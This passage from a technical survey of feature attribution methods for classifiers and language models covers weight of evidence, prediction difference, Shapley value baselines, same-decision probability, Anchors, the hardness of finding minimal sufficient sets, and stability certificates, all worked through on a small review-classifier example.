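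Li and Ting use the same two likelihoods but subtract them instead of dividing. Their score for "excellent" would be $2/3 - 2/5 = 4/15$, and for the absence of "refund" it would be $1 - 1/5 = 4/5$. For a component taken alone, the score always has the same sign as the weight of evidence, but its size may not agree. Rare words get low scores even when they are strong evidence. A word that occurs in 1% of positive reviews and 0.1% of negative ones multiplies the odds by ten, but its score is only 0.009.

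### Averaging out one component

Someone who has the whole review in front of them may want to know what "excellent" adds to the rest of it. Prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed in 2008, answers this question. It compares the classifier's probability for class $c$ given the whole input $x$ with its probability when component $i$ is unknown. Few classifiers accept an input marked "unknown", and retraining a large network without each component would take far too long. The method therefore tries out possible values $v$ of the component and averages the results:

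$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_v p(v\mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c\mid x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without component $i$. The score is the change in log odds:

$$\mathrm{WE}_i = \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c\mid x) - \log_2 \mathrm{odds}(c\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

As with occlusion, "excellent" does not change the probability of a positive decision, because "superb" keeps the review positive without it. If we don't know whether the review contains "refund", that probability is 1/2, and learning that the word is absent raises it to 1.

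| Component | Taken alone | With the others in place |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 3/8 to 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| "superb" | 3/8 to 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| absence of "refund" | 3/8 to 3/4 | 1/2 to 1 |

Both columns measure how a component changes the odds of a positive decision, and they differ only in what the reader already knows. If the replacement values are drawn from their distribution given the rest of the input, the prediction difference equals the component's weight of evidence given all the other components.

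Certainty is also a problem for this score, because the odds of an event with probability 1 are infinite. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko avoid this by replacing each probability $p$ with $(pN+1)/(N+K)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. The largest scores then depend partly on the size of the training set. For example, the absence of "refund" scores about 10 bits for a classifier trained on a thousand reviews and 20 bits for one trained on a million, even if both follow the same rule.

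Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted the method to photographs. The original version drew each replacement value independently of the other components, which is a poor approximation for pixels because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Their version removes a 10 by 10 pixel patch and draws ten replacements from a normal distribution that depends on the two-pixel border around it. The patch slides across the image, and each pixel's score is the average over the patches that contained it. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 46,225 patch positions, so it requires about 460,000 runs of the network. One image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

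The maps are signed, so they show evidence against a decision as well as for it. In a photograph that the network classified as a cockatoo, the bird's face counted for the decision and parts of its body counted against it, probably because those parts supported the network's second choice, a white wolf. The maps concentrated more on the object when replacement values fit the surroundings than when they were drawn independently of them. Zintgraf and colleagues judged this by eye, so it isn't evidence that the more concentrated maps are more accurate.

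The maps are tighter because a pixel scores highly only if it matters for the class and is also hard to predict from its neighbours. When the neighbours determine a pixel, the replacements look like the original and the output barely changes. Whether such a pixel should score low depends on whether the score is meant to measure the information the pixel adds or what the network uses.

### A log-ratio score for language models

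Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to a prompt and the response that a language model gives to it. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r$ the response and $p_i$ the token at position $i$ in the prompt. The score is

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

The denominator is the probability of the response when the token at position $i$ could be anything in the vocabulary $V$. The prompt keeps its length, and only the identity of that token is unknown. Averaging over the possible tokens gives

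$$P(r\mid p_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v\in V} P(r\mid p_{<i}, v, p_{>i})\; P(v\mid p_{<i}, p_{>i})$$

where $p_{<i}$ and $p_{>i}$ are the parts of the prompt before and after the gap. The first factor is easy to find. One puts $v$ in the gap, runs the model, and multiplies the probabilities that it gives to the successive tokens of the response.

The second factor is harder, because a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, and the gap also has tokens after it. Bayes' rule supplies what is missing:

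$$P(v\mid p_{<i}, p_{>i}) = \frac{P(v\mid p_{<i})\; P(p_{>i}\mid p_{<i}, v)}{\sum_{u\in V} P(u\mid p_{<i})\; P(p_{>i}\mid p_{<i}, u)}$$

Every term on the right is an ordinary forward prediction. A token is a likely candidate for the gap if it follows naturally from the text before it and makes the text after it probable. The language model therefore serves as its own reference distribution, without a second model.

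Suppose that only two tokens, A and B, could fill a gap. The text before the gap gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the text after it has a probability of 0.01 following A and 0.09 following B. Multiplying these gives 0.006 for A and 0.036 for B, so the probability of A is 1/7 and that of B is 6/7. If the response has a probability of 0.5 with A and 0.1 with B, its weighted average probability is about 0.16. With natural logarithms, the score is 1.16 if the prompt contains A and −0.45 if it contains B.

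A negative score means that the response would have been more probable, on average, with the token unknown. Shilpika and colleagues describe this as the model preferring other tokens, given its response. One of their prompts had two parts, labelled "Passage" and "Question", and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. A small Llama model, which split "Passage" into the tokens "Pass" and "age", gave a garbled response. The token "age" had a negative score, and the more likely token in its position was "entence". Changing the label to either the non-word "Passentence" or "Sentence" produced a coherent answer.

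Bayes' rule also gives the score a second form, just as it does for weight of evidence:

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(p_i\mid p_{\setminus i}, r)}{P(p_i\mid p_{\setminus i})}$$

The score is positive if seeing the response makes the prompt token easier to guess. Because the numerator is at most 1, the score can't exceed the logarithm of $1/P(p_i\mid p_{\setminus i})$. If the rest of the prompt already gives a token a probability of 0.9, its score is at most 0.11, however much the model relies on it. This probably partly explains why, in the experiments, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the context.

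The experiments covered seven prompts and eight models, all small by current standards, with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. On six of the models, Shilpika and colleagues compared the score with five other methods, including LIME and occlusion, using four measures of faithfulness. In most cases, the score was better than the other methods or close to them. With only seven prompts, these results show that the score is usable but hardly establish a ranking of the methods.

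They also treat tokens that are hard to guess but have scores near zero as noise, and take frequent noise as a sign of incomplete training. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the two oldest models, had more of it. The inference seems shaky because a name, such as Tim at the start of one prompt, can be both hard to guess and irrelevant to the response even in a perfectly trained model.

The method takes a lot of computation because its sums run over the whole vocabulary. For a 30-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it has to run three million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest keeping only the most probable candidate tokens but haven't yet tested this. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

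The paper states that its method does not try to describe anything relating to the "model decision process", because it concerns only the statistics of text. This limit is right because two models that give the same probabilities to every text have the same scores, even if they compute those probabilities in completely different ways.

### What to put in place of a missing component

Every method that removes a component must replace it with something. The simplest replacement is a fixed blank, such as a grey square, a padding token or an embedding of zeros. But photographs rarely contain grey squares, and padding tokens don't occur in the middle of sentences. Training corrects a network's output only on the inputs it receives, so it hasn't corrected the output on inputs like these.

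Kim and colleagues show the effect on the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, so the comma appears to have multiplied the odds of a positive decision by almost 6, more than the absence of "refund" does in the three-word classifier. Averaging over plausible replacements, weighted by how likely each was, gave 0.978, which almost eliminated the comma's apparent effect. Networks tend to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so replacing an unimportant token with padding can make it look important.

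A blank can also hide a component. With the empty review as its baseline, Integrated Gradients gave the absence of "refund" no credit.

Independent draws replace the component with a value from another real input, regardless of the rest of the current input. Each value is realistic, but the combination may not be, like a 20-year-old loan applicant with 30 years of work experience. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two versions. The first draws all the missing components from the same real input, so they at least fit each other. The second draws each one separately, which produces more impossible combinations. The analysts in that study rated the second version the clearest, even though its inputs are less realistic.

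Conditional draws take the missing values from inputs that resemble the current one in the remaining components. This gives realistic combinations if the distribution is known, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that it is typically unknown and has to be approximated. Looking up matching rows in the data works badly because, with a dozen known columns, there may be no other matching row, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that the attributions are highly sensitive to such gaps. A fitted distribution fills the gaps, but *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that the attributions then inherit its errors. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that uses a second classifier to discard implausible combinations, but the attributions then depend on how good that classifier is.

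For text and images, a generative model can supply the conditional draws. Kim and colleagues use BERT, a language model trained to guess hidden words from the text on both sides. They compute the prediction difference as

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v\in V} p_{\mathrm{BERT}}(v\mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c\mid x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 tokens, so the method drops candidates with a probability below 0.00001 and rescales the remaining probabilities. Each word's score compares it with its likely alternatives. In a negative review that called a film "a bit disappointing", "bit" counted against the negative decision because a word like "very" could have stood there instead, an effect that blanking the word did not reveal.

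Kim and colleagues compared the methods by replacing the highest-ranked words in 700 film reviews and tracking how quickly the class's probability fell. The average area under the curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for BERT's fill-ins, 0.517 for an "unknown word" token and 0.528 for padding. The differences are small, and the test favours the fill-ins because it also used BERT to replace the words.

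*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) proposes changing the classifier instead, by including inputs with blanks in its training so that blanks are no longer unfamiliar. According to the paper's supplement, this reduced accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points on average over six text datasets. Generated fill-ins needed no retraining but were more than ten times slower than the other replacements, even with only ten samples. Training with blanks is easy for a developer who plans ahead, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use, because retraining produces a different network.

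### Crediting a component that the classifier never reads

Realistic inputs have a cost of their own. Suppose that "excellent" and "superb" always occur together, in half of all reviews, and that a new classifier calls a review positive exactly when it contains "excellent". It never reads "superb". For a review with both words, the chance of a positive decision is:

| Known words | Conditional draws | Independent draws |
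|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| only "excellent" | 1 | 1 |
| only "superb" | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of draw give "superb" different scores. With conditional draws, a review that contains "superb" must also contain "excellent", so a positive decision is certain. "Superb" is then the strongest possible evidence, and the two words have equal Shapley values of 1/4. With independent draws, "superb" gets 0 and "excellent" gets 1/2. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue against conditional draws with a numerical version of this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*.

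Prediction difference analysis gives a score of 0 to any component that the classifier doesn't use, because it varies only that component and keeps the others fixed. But when it draws replacements conditional on the other components, it can also give 0 to a component that the classifier does use. Suppose the classifier uses only the word "excellent". If "excellent" is removed and "superb" remains, every replacement is "excellent" again, so the output doesn't change and "excellent" scores 0.

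Janzing and colleagues rest their case on causation. They distinguish a person's actual features from the numbers that someone enters into a program. A person's income may be tied to their age, but anyone can enter a different income and leave the age alone. To find out what an input does to the output, one should set that input and let the others vary as they usually do. Observing an input is different from setting it, because an observation also carries information about the other inputs. If $T$ is the set of known components and $\bar T$ the rest, the expected output $Y$ after setting the known ones is

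$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_T = x_T)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})]$$

where $X_{\bar T}$ comes from its ordinary distribution, regardless of $x_T$. This is the version of independent draws that keeps the missing components consistent with each other. SHAP's original theory called for conditional draws, and its software used independent ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation was right and the theory wrong, and they warn others not to "improve" the software by making it conditional.

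The opposing argument is that drawing features independently tests the classifier on inputs it will never encounter in use. Sarpong and Commey attribute this view to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were concerned with risk management and objected that strongly correlated features can receive implausibly large attributions. Li and Ting's objection to artificial inputs goes further, since it rules out LIME and the usual implementations of SHAP. Computing their own score requires only a dataset and the decisions already made on it, without running the classifier on new inputs. In the example, "superb" and "excellent" receive the same score.

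Adding a second classifier that reads only "superb" makes the disagreement sharper. It makes the same decision as the first on every review that ever occurs. The two classifiers have identical scores with conditional draws, but their scores are reversed with independent draws. This difference matters to someone who worries that reviewers might start to use the words separately, but not to someone who wants to know what kind of review gets a positive decision, because it comes entirely from reviews that nobody has written.

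Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years among 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit with independent draws, but conditional draws gave it some and reduced the credit given to the other features. They suggest that conditional draws could therefore help to expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out, though they concede that looking at the correlations would also work.

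Their next experiment used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time. Following the ranking from independent draws lowered the predicted risk much faster. The result was close to inevitable. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the Shapley value from independent draws is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

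which is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature $i$ is set to its average. The experiment illustrates what the score means more than it tests it. It also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

Conditional draws did better in biology. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes with conditional draws recovered more of the 40 than ranking them with independent draws, because a gene the model ignored could still get credit through the genes correlated with it. But if a model spreads its weights over correlated genes, independent draws spread the credit too, so a biologist could also solve the problem by choosing that kind of model.

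A bank that explains its own model to an applicant should therefore use independent draws, while a scientist who uses a model to learn about the world has more reason to use conditional ones. Readers often can't tell which kind was used. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for tree-based models, use independent draws by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, however, describes the conditional version as standard.

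## The probability that the decision holds when other inputs are unknown

Weights of evidence and Shapley values measure how much a probability changes. The same-decision probability is a probability in its own right. One keeps some of the input's components, draws the rest from the reference distribution and runs the classifier. The same-decision probability is the chance that the decision matches the original one:

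$$\mathrm{SDP}(S) = P\big(C(z) = C(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big)$$

Here $C(x)$ is the decision for the input $x$, $S$ is the set of fixed components, and $z$ is a random input that agrees with $x$ on $S$. A value of 0.9 means that nine in ten such inputs get the same decision as $x$. Anyone who can draw such inputs can check this by counting how many get that decision. Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi introduced the measure in 2010 for decisions that compare a probability with a threshold.

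For the three-word review, the probability that the decision holds is 3/8 when no words are fixed, 1/2 when "excellent" is fixed as present, 3/4 when "refund" is fixed as absent, and 1 when both are fixed. These are the same values used earlier for SHAP.

The same-decision probability with no inputs fixed should always be reported alongside the others. Suppose that 99% of emails pass a spam filter. For an email that passes, this probability is 0.99 with no words fixed. If fixing one word also gives 0.99, that word does not make the decision more likely.

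A set of inputs with a same-decision probability of 1 guarantees the decision. In the review, two such sets tie for smallest, and each pairs a word of praise with the absence of "refund". A program that reports only one of them omits the other word of praise, which could replace the reported one and still guarantee the decision.

Sets that guarantee the decision also tend to need many components. In *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) studied a classifier that predicts a person's income from 11 features of a census record. They used brute force to find the smallest sets of features that guarantee its decision. These sets had 4.3 features on average, but two features were enough for an average same-decision probability of 0.95. Most work in this area therefore looks for small sets that make the decision very likely instead of certain.

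### When fixing one more component lowers the probability

A different review contains "excellent" but neither of the other two words, and the classifier labels it positive. Fixing only the absence of "refund" gives a same-decision probability of 3/4. Also fixing the absence of "superb" lowers it to 1/2, because the decision then depends only on whether "excellent" is present.

This makes it harder to say when a set is as small as it can be. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, start from all the sets whose same-decision probability reaches a chosen threshold, and define three kinds of minimal set among them:

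- A smallest set has the fewest components of all.
- A subset-minimal set contains no smaller set that reaches the threshold.
- A locally minimal set falls below the threshold if any single component goes.

A simple algorithm produces a locally minimal set. It starts with every component and keeps dropping any whose removal leaves the probability at or above the threshold. When the threshold is 1, the result is also subset-minimal, because fixing more components can't lower a probability of 1. With a lower threshold, the algorithm can stop at a set that has a smaller subset meeting the threshold.

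For example, suppose a fraud filter passes a payment if the card and the delivery address are both domestic or both foreign. 90% of cards and 90% of addresses are domestic, independently. A payment with a foreign card and a foreign address passes. With nothing fixed, the same-decision probability is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. With only the card or only the address fixed, it is 0.1, and with both fixed it is 1. If the threshold is 0.8, the algorithm starts with both components and keeps both, because dropping either one lowers the probability to 0.1, even though the empty set meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues report that such cases were rare in their experiments.

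The probability can be computed exactly for some simple classifiers, such as decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions about the features. Every input follows exactly one path through the tree. The number of inputs on a path is the product of the numbers of values that each feature can take there, and these products can be added up for all paths that end in the same decision. In one example, two of three features guarantee the decision. Fixing only one of the two leaves 16 possible inputs, and 15 of them get the same decision, so the same-decision probability is 15/16. Counting inputs this way gives the correct probability only if all combinations of values are equally likely, which is seldom true of real data.

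### Anchors

A neural network has no such paths to count. Anchors, a 2018 method from the researchers who developed LIME, needs only the classifier's decisions. It looks for a rule of the form "whenever these components are present, the decision is the same". It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each component in turn. To estimate a rule's precision, it runs the classifier on randomly altered copies of the input that satisfy the rule and counts how often the decision stays the same. It then extends the best few rules until one reaches a chosen precision, such as 0.95.

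Precision is the same-decision probability with the altered copies as the reference distribution. A rule that fixes every component has a precision of 1, so some rule always reaches the target. But Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) point out that nothing guarantees a short rule.

The precision can also be lower on realistic inputs. Wang and colleagues applied Anchors to a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 5s, with a target precision of 0.95. They measured the same-decision probability of its rules on digits drawn from a model of the real images. The average over 50 images was 0.66, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two digits. On the census data, Anchors reached 0.98 with two features on average.

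The test on digits favours Wang and colleagues' method, because the method chooses its pixels with the same model of the images that the test uses. Anchors was set to reach a precision of 0.95 on its own altered copies, and may well have done so. Still, the gap shows that a precision of 0.95 means little unless the reader knows which inputs it refers to.

### Searching by expected prediction

The same-decision probability ignores how confident the classifier is. It treats a score just above the decision threshold in the same way as a score of 0.99. Wang and colleagues therefore search with a different quantity, the expected prediction, which is the average score when the components outside $S$ are unknown:

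$$\mathrm{EP}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the class. The expected prediction is also easier to compute than the same-decision probability, which is NP-hard to compute exactly even when the classifier and the reference distribution are both naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest models. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For decision trees, a computer can find the expected prediction exactly and quickly if the reference distribution is a probabilistic circuit, a type of model designed to make such averages easy to compute.

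A high expected prediction also guarantees a certain same-decision probability. Let $T$ be the decision threshold, $U$ the highest score that is possible once $S$ is fixed, and $q$ the same-decision probability for an input with a positive decision. Inputs with a negative decision score less than $T$, and the others score at most $U$. The average therefore can't exceed $(1-q)T + qU$, and rearranging gives

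$$\mathrm{SDP}(S) \ge \frac{\mathrm{EP}(S) - T}{U - T}$$

Suppose the review classifier outputs 0.88 for every positive review and 0.12 for every negative one, and the threshold is 0.5. Fixing only the absence of "refund" gives an expected prediction of $0.75 \times 0.88 + 0.25 \times 0.12 = 0.69$. The bound is $0.19/0.38 = 0.5$, while the true same-decision probability is 0.75. Fixing "excellent" as well raises the expected prediction to 0.88 and the bound to 1, which equals the true probability.

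Wang and colleagues define a sufficient explanation as a set of at most $k$ components with the highest possible expected prediction. Among tied sets, they prefer the one whose values are most common in the data. This rule also favours shorter sets, because removing a component can never make the remaining values rarer.

A beam search looks for these sets, starting from the empty set and trying each possible component. It keeps the best few results, tries adding each possible component to those, and continues until the sets have $k$ components. On the review, with $k = 2$, it picks the absence of "refund" first and then either word of praise. For digits with 784 pixels, a limit of 30 pixels and five candidates per round, the search evaluates up to about 118,000 sets. This took about six minutes per image on 16 processor threads. Because the search discards most candidates, it can miss the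 best set.

It still did well on the digits. The average same-decision probability was 0.86 with as many pixels as Anchors used for the same image, and 0.99 with 10 pixels. Some of the chosen pixels were black where the other digit would have had ink, so the absence of ink supported the decision, much as the absence of "refund" supports a positive one. On the census data, the two methods did about equally well.

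### Checking a set and finding the smallest one

Checking one given set is cheap. One draws $N$ random inputs that agree with the original on the set, runs the classifier on each, and counts how often the decision stays the same. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a count is likely to stray from the true probability. For an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

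$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

inputs. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, apply this formula to a related probability. An error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs of the classifier. The number of components doesn't appear in the formula, so 738 runs are enough for a photograph as well as for a three-word review, provided that one can draw from the reference distribution.

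Finding the smallest good set can take far more computation than checking one set. An input with 100 components has about 75 million sets of five, and checking them all at 738 runs each would take about 56 billion runs. A search over many sets also tends to select one whose estimate is too high by chance, so the chosen set needs a new estimate from a fresh sample.

Koriche and colleagues survey what theorists have proved about this search. A 2021 result shows that, for neural networks, finding the smallest set that reaches a given same-decision probability is NP^PP-hard. Solutions to a problem in NP may be hard to find, but a computer can check a proposed one quickly, whereas in NP^PP even checking a solution can require counting over exponentially many cases. The standard example is deciding whether some variables of a logical formula can be set so that most settings of the others make it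 true. This resembles choosing which components to fix so that most values of the others preserve the decision.

These results are compatible with the quick check by sampling. Whether a probability is at least 0.95 can depend on a single input out of $2^{100}$, which no practical sample would reveal. A sample can only show that the probability is close to 0.95, which is enough for most purposes.

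Allowing a somewhat larger set doesn't make the problem much easier in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of components and $\alpha$ is any positive number. Returning the whole input already guarantees a factor of $d$, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a much better result. The same limit applies to decision trees.

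In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to the possibility that fixing another feature lowers the probability that the decision holds. They compare this with a global version of the problem, where the goal is to find one set of features for the whole classifier that makes this probability high on average over all inputs. Fixing another feature never lowers that average.

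Fixing whether "refund" is present gives an average same-decision probability of 13/16 over the eight reviews. Also fixing whether "superb" is present raises the average to 7/8. The probability for the review with only "excellent" falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but gains on other reviews outweigh this. In general, if a fraction $p_c$ of the inputs that share the fixed values belong to class $c$, their average same-decision probability is $\sum_c p_c^2$. Fixing another value splits these inputs into smaller groups, which cannot lower the average across them.

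Because the global value never falls as features are added, dropping features one at a time always ends in a subset-minimal set. Bassan and colleagues prove that this procedure takes polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, if the reference distribution is a fixed dataset. If the features are independent, adding them greedily gives a set whose size is within a known factor of the smallest. For a single input to a neural network, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can come within any bounded factor of the smallest set unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one example.

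The global result shows which words the classifier needs in general. These may not be the words that led it to classify a particular review as positive, so the global result doesn't explain that decision.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. The networks in the proofs have logical formulas built into them, and trained networks may be much easier to explain. The beam search on handwritten digits found sets of 10 pixels with a same-decision probability of 0.99. Nobody knows whether nine pixels would have been enough, but a user who wants a short explanation with a known reliability doesn't need the smallest possible set.

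### Sparse linear explanations

A set of components doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the output. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan with an interest rate of 8%. The applicant's low debt takes 3 percentage points off the rate, and a short credit history adds 11. Naming the two features wouldn't show that they have opposite effects.

Koriche and colleagues use a linear function instead. They code each component as +1 or −1, and the output $f(x)$ as a number between −1 and 1. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. An explanation is a list of weights $w$, at most $k$ of them nonzero, that reproduces the output exactly: $w \cdot x = f(x)$. They call this condition anchoring, though it has nothing to do with Anchors. The relevance error is

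$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(f(z) - f(x)\big)^2 \;\Big|\; w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Big]$$

With two classes, the squared term divided by 4 is 0 if the decisions match and 1 if they differ, so $R(w)$ is the probability of a different decision among inputs with the same value of the linear function.

Such inputs can differ from $x$ on the weighted components if the differences cancel, but weights from a numerical optimiser will seldom allow exact cancellation. When the differences can't cancel, the condition $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$ just fixes the components with nonzero weights, and the relevance error is 1 minus the same-decision probability of those components. For a classifier, the nonzero weights then show directions, but their values don't affect the probability.

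Minimising the relevance error is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, like the search for sets. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, which drops the condition and compares the linear function with the model on all random inputs:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14\big(w\cdot z - f(z)\big)^2\Big]$$

An ordinary sample is enough to estimate this. The random inputs are altered copies of $x$ in which each component keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$. A larger $\sigma$ keeps the copies closer to $x$. The two errors satisfy

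$$R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k\, F(w)$$

The proof uses the group of inputs $z$ with $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$. The linear function equals $f(x)$ on this group, so the two errors have the same terms there. Because the terms are nonnegative, averaging over only this group instead of all inputs can raise the average by at most a factor of 1 over the group's probability. That probability is at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$, because the group includes every copy of $x$ that keeps all $k$ weighted components.

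In the review example, suppose the weights are 1/2 each for "excellent" and the absence of "refund". These two inputs guarantee the decision, so the relevance error is 0. If all eight reviews are equally likely ($\sigma = 0$), the fidelity error is 1/8 and the factor is 4, so the bound on the error is 1/2. With $\sigma = 2$, each component changes in about one copy in eight, and the bound falls to 0.07.

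In the main experiment, Koriche and colleagues explained neural networks trained on 16 datasets, with $k = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and 5,000 samples per explanation. With these settings, the factor in the bound is 4.8. On the eight classification datasets, the average fidelity error of their exact method ranged from 0.10 to 0.22. The bound is therefore too weak to be useful on any of these datasets, because it allows a different decision about half the time or more. It works much better on the eight regression datasets, where the output is continuous and the fidelity errors were at most 0.023. The formal guarantee also requires far more than 5,000 samples, about 2.9 million for an input with 100 components and a sampling error of 0.1.

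The comparison with LIME doesn't depend on the bound. LIME stayed within the limit of five components, but in all 160 tests its linear function didn't reproduce the model's output for the input being explained. In 7 of the 80 classification tests, the two outputs differed by more than 1, enough to put the input on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes.

LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact method in about two thirds of the tests. This advantage correlated closely with the size of the discrepancy ($r = 0.92$), as one would expect if LIME gained it by ignoring the anchoring condition. Koriche and colleagues' methods had consistently lower relevance error than LIME across different values of $k$, $\sigma$ and the sample size. They are therefore a better choice than LIME for a user who wants to know how reliably five features fix the decision.

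The exact method is practical only for smaller inputs. It proved its answer optimal within two minutes in every test with up to 69 binary components, but in only 2 of 60 tests with 149 or more. An approximate method took at most 0.14 seconds, and its fidelity errors were almost the same as the exact method's.

### Soft stability

A user may already have an attribution and want to know how far to trust its top components. Jin and colleagues test this by keeping only those components and blanking out the rest. They then restore up to $r$ of the blanked components, chosen at random, and check whether the classifier's prediction changes. The stability rate $\tau_r$ is the probability that it stays the same:

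$$\tau_r = P\big(C(x_{A'}) = C(x_A)\big)$$

Here $x_A$ is the input with only the top components $A$ visible, and $A'$ is $A$ plus up to $r$ others. In one example, an image classifier recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from only the patches of a photograph that LIME selected. Restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

The restored components have their real values, so this test needs no reference distribution. But most of the input stays blank, and classifiers can behave oddly on such inputs. The stability rate also differs from the same-decision probability because it compares predictions with the prediction for the blanked input, not with the original decision.

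The stability rate can mislead, as the review shows. Suppose an attribution selects only "excellent", and blanking the absence of "refund" means adding the word, as it did for occlusion. The blanked review contains "excellent" and "refund", so it is negative. Restoring nothing or only "superb" leaves it negative, while restoring only the absence of "refund" makes it positive. The stability rate for $r = 1$ is therefore 2/3, but the stable prediction is the opposite of the original decision. A stability rate should come with a check that the selected components alone give the original decision.

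Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by sampling, using the same formula as for any other proportion. In their experiments they accepted an error of 0.1 at 90% confidence, which takes 150 runs. If every sampled prediction stays the same, 59 runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the possible additions would change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this a certificate of hard stability, a term they otherwise use for explanations that no small addition can overturn. The term is too strong here, because the sample would probably miss a few exceptions among millions of possible additions.

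An older method rules out exceptions, but only for a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over copies of the input with random parts removed. If each part stays with probability $\lambda$, the method can't guarantee that the decision holds when more than $1/(2\lambda)$ parts are added. Keeping a quarter of the image on average limits the guarantee to at most two added patches, and removing that much makes the classifier less accurate.

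Jin and colleagues tested 2,000 photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and 10,653 short texts from Twitter. They kept the top quarter of the components according to each of four attribution methods, and a random quarter for comparison. On the image classifiers, the selections from LIME and SHAP were more stable than those from Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four were more stable than the random selection. On RoBERTa, a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart, possibly because a quarter of a short text is only a few words, which may be too few to determine the decision regardless of which words are kept.

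Light smoothing, which kept at least half of the components on average, often made predictions more stable but slightly less accurate. Stability improved most for the convolutional image networks. However, smoothing changes the classifier, so the explanation applies to the smoothed version.

### From a set to a single component

All these probabilities belong to sets, but users often want a number for each word or pixel. One can fix a single component and leave all the others unknown, or fix all the others and leave that one unknown. For the original review, with both words of praise, this gives:

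| Component | Only this one known | Only this one unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "excellent" | 1/2 | 1 |
| "superb" | 1/2 | 1 |
| absence of "refund" | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The first column can miss components that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if two particular words are both present or both absent, and each word appears independently in half of all reviews. The same-decision probability is 1/2 with nothing fixed or with only one of the words fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Fixing either word alone would also give 1/2 if the classifier ignored both and based its decision on a third, equally common word.

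In the second column, a high number means that the decision is likely to hold when the component is unknown. Both words of praise get a 1, so the decision is certain to hold if only one of them is unknown. If both are unknown, the same-decision probability falls to 3/4.

Averaging over many sets, as Shapley values do, takes account of both situations, but the result is no longer a probability.

One can also report a set with its probability and show how far the probability falls when each member becomes unknown. The presence of "excellent" and the absence of "refund" together give a probability of 1, which falls to 3/4 when "excellent" is unknown and to 1/2 when "refund" is unknown. These numbers are still probabilities that anyone can check by counting. However, "superb" gets no number, and if the search had chosen the other smallest set, "excellent" would have been left out instead.

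## The probability that an input was necessary or sufficient

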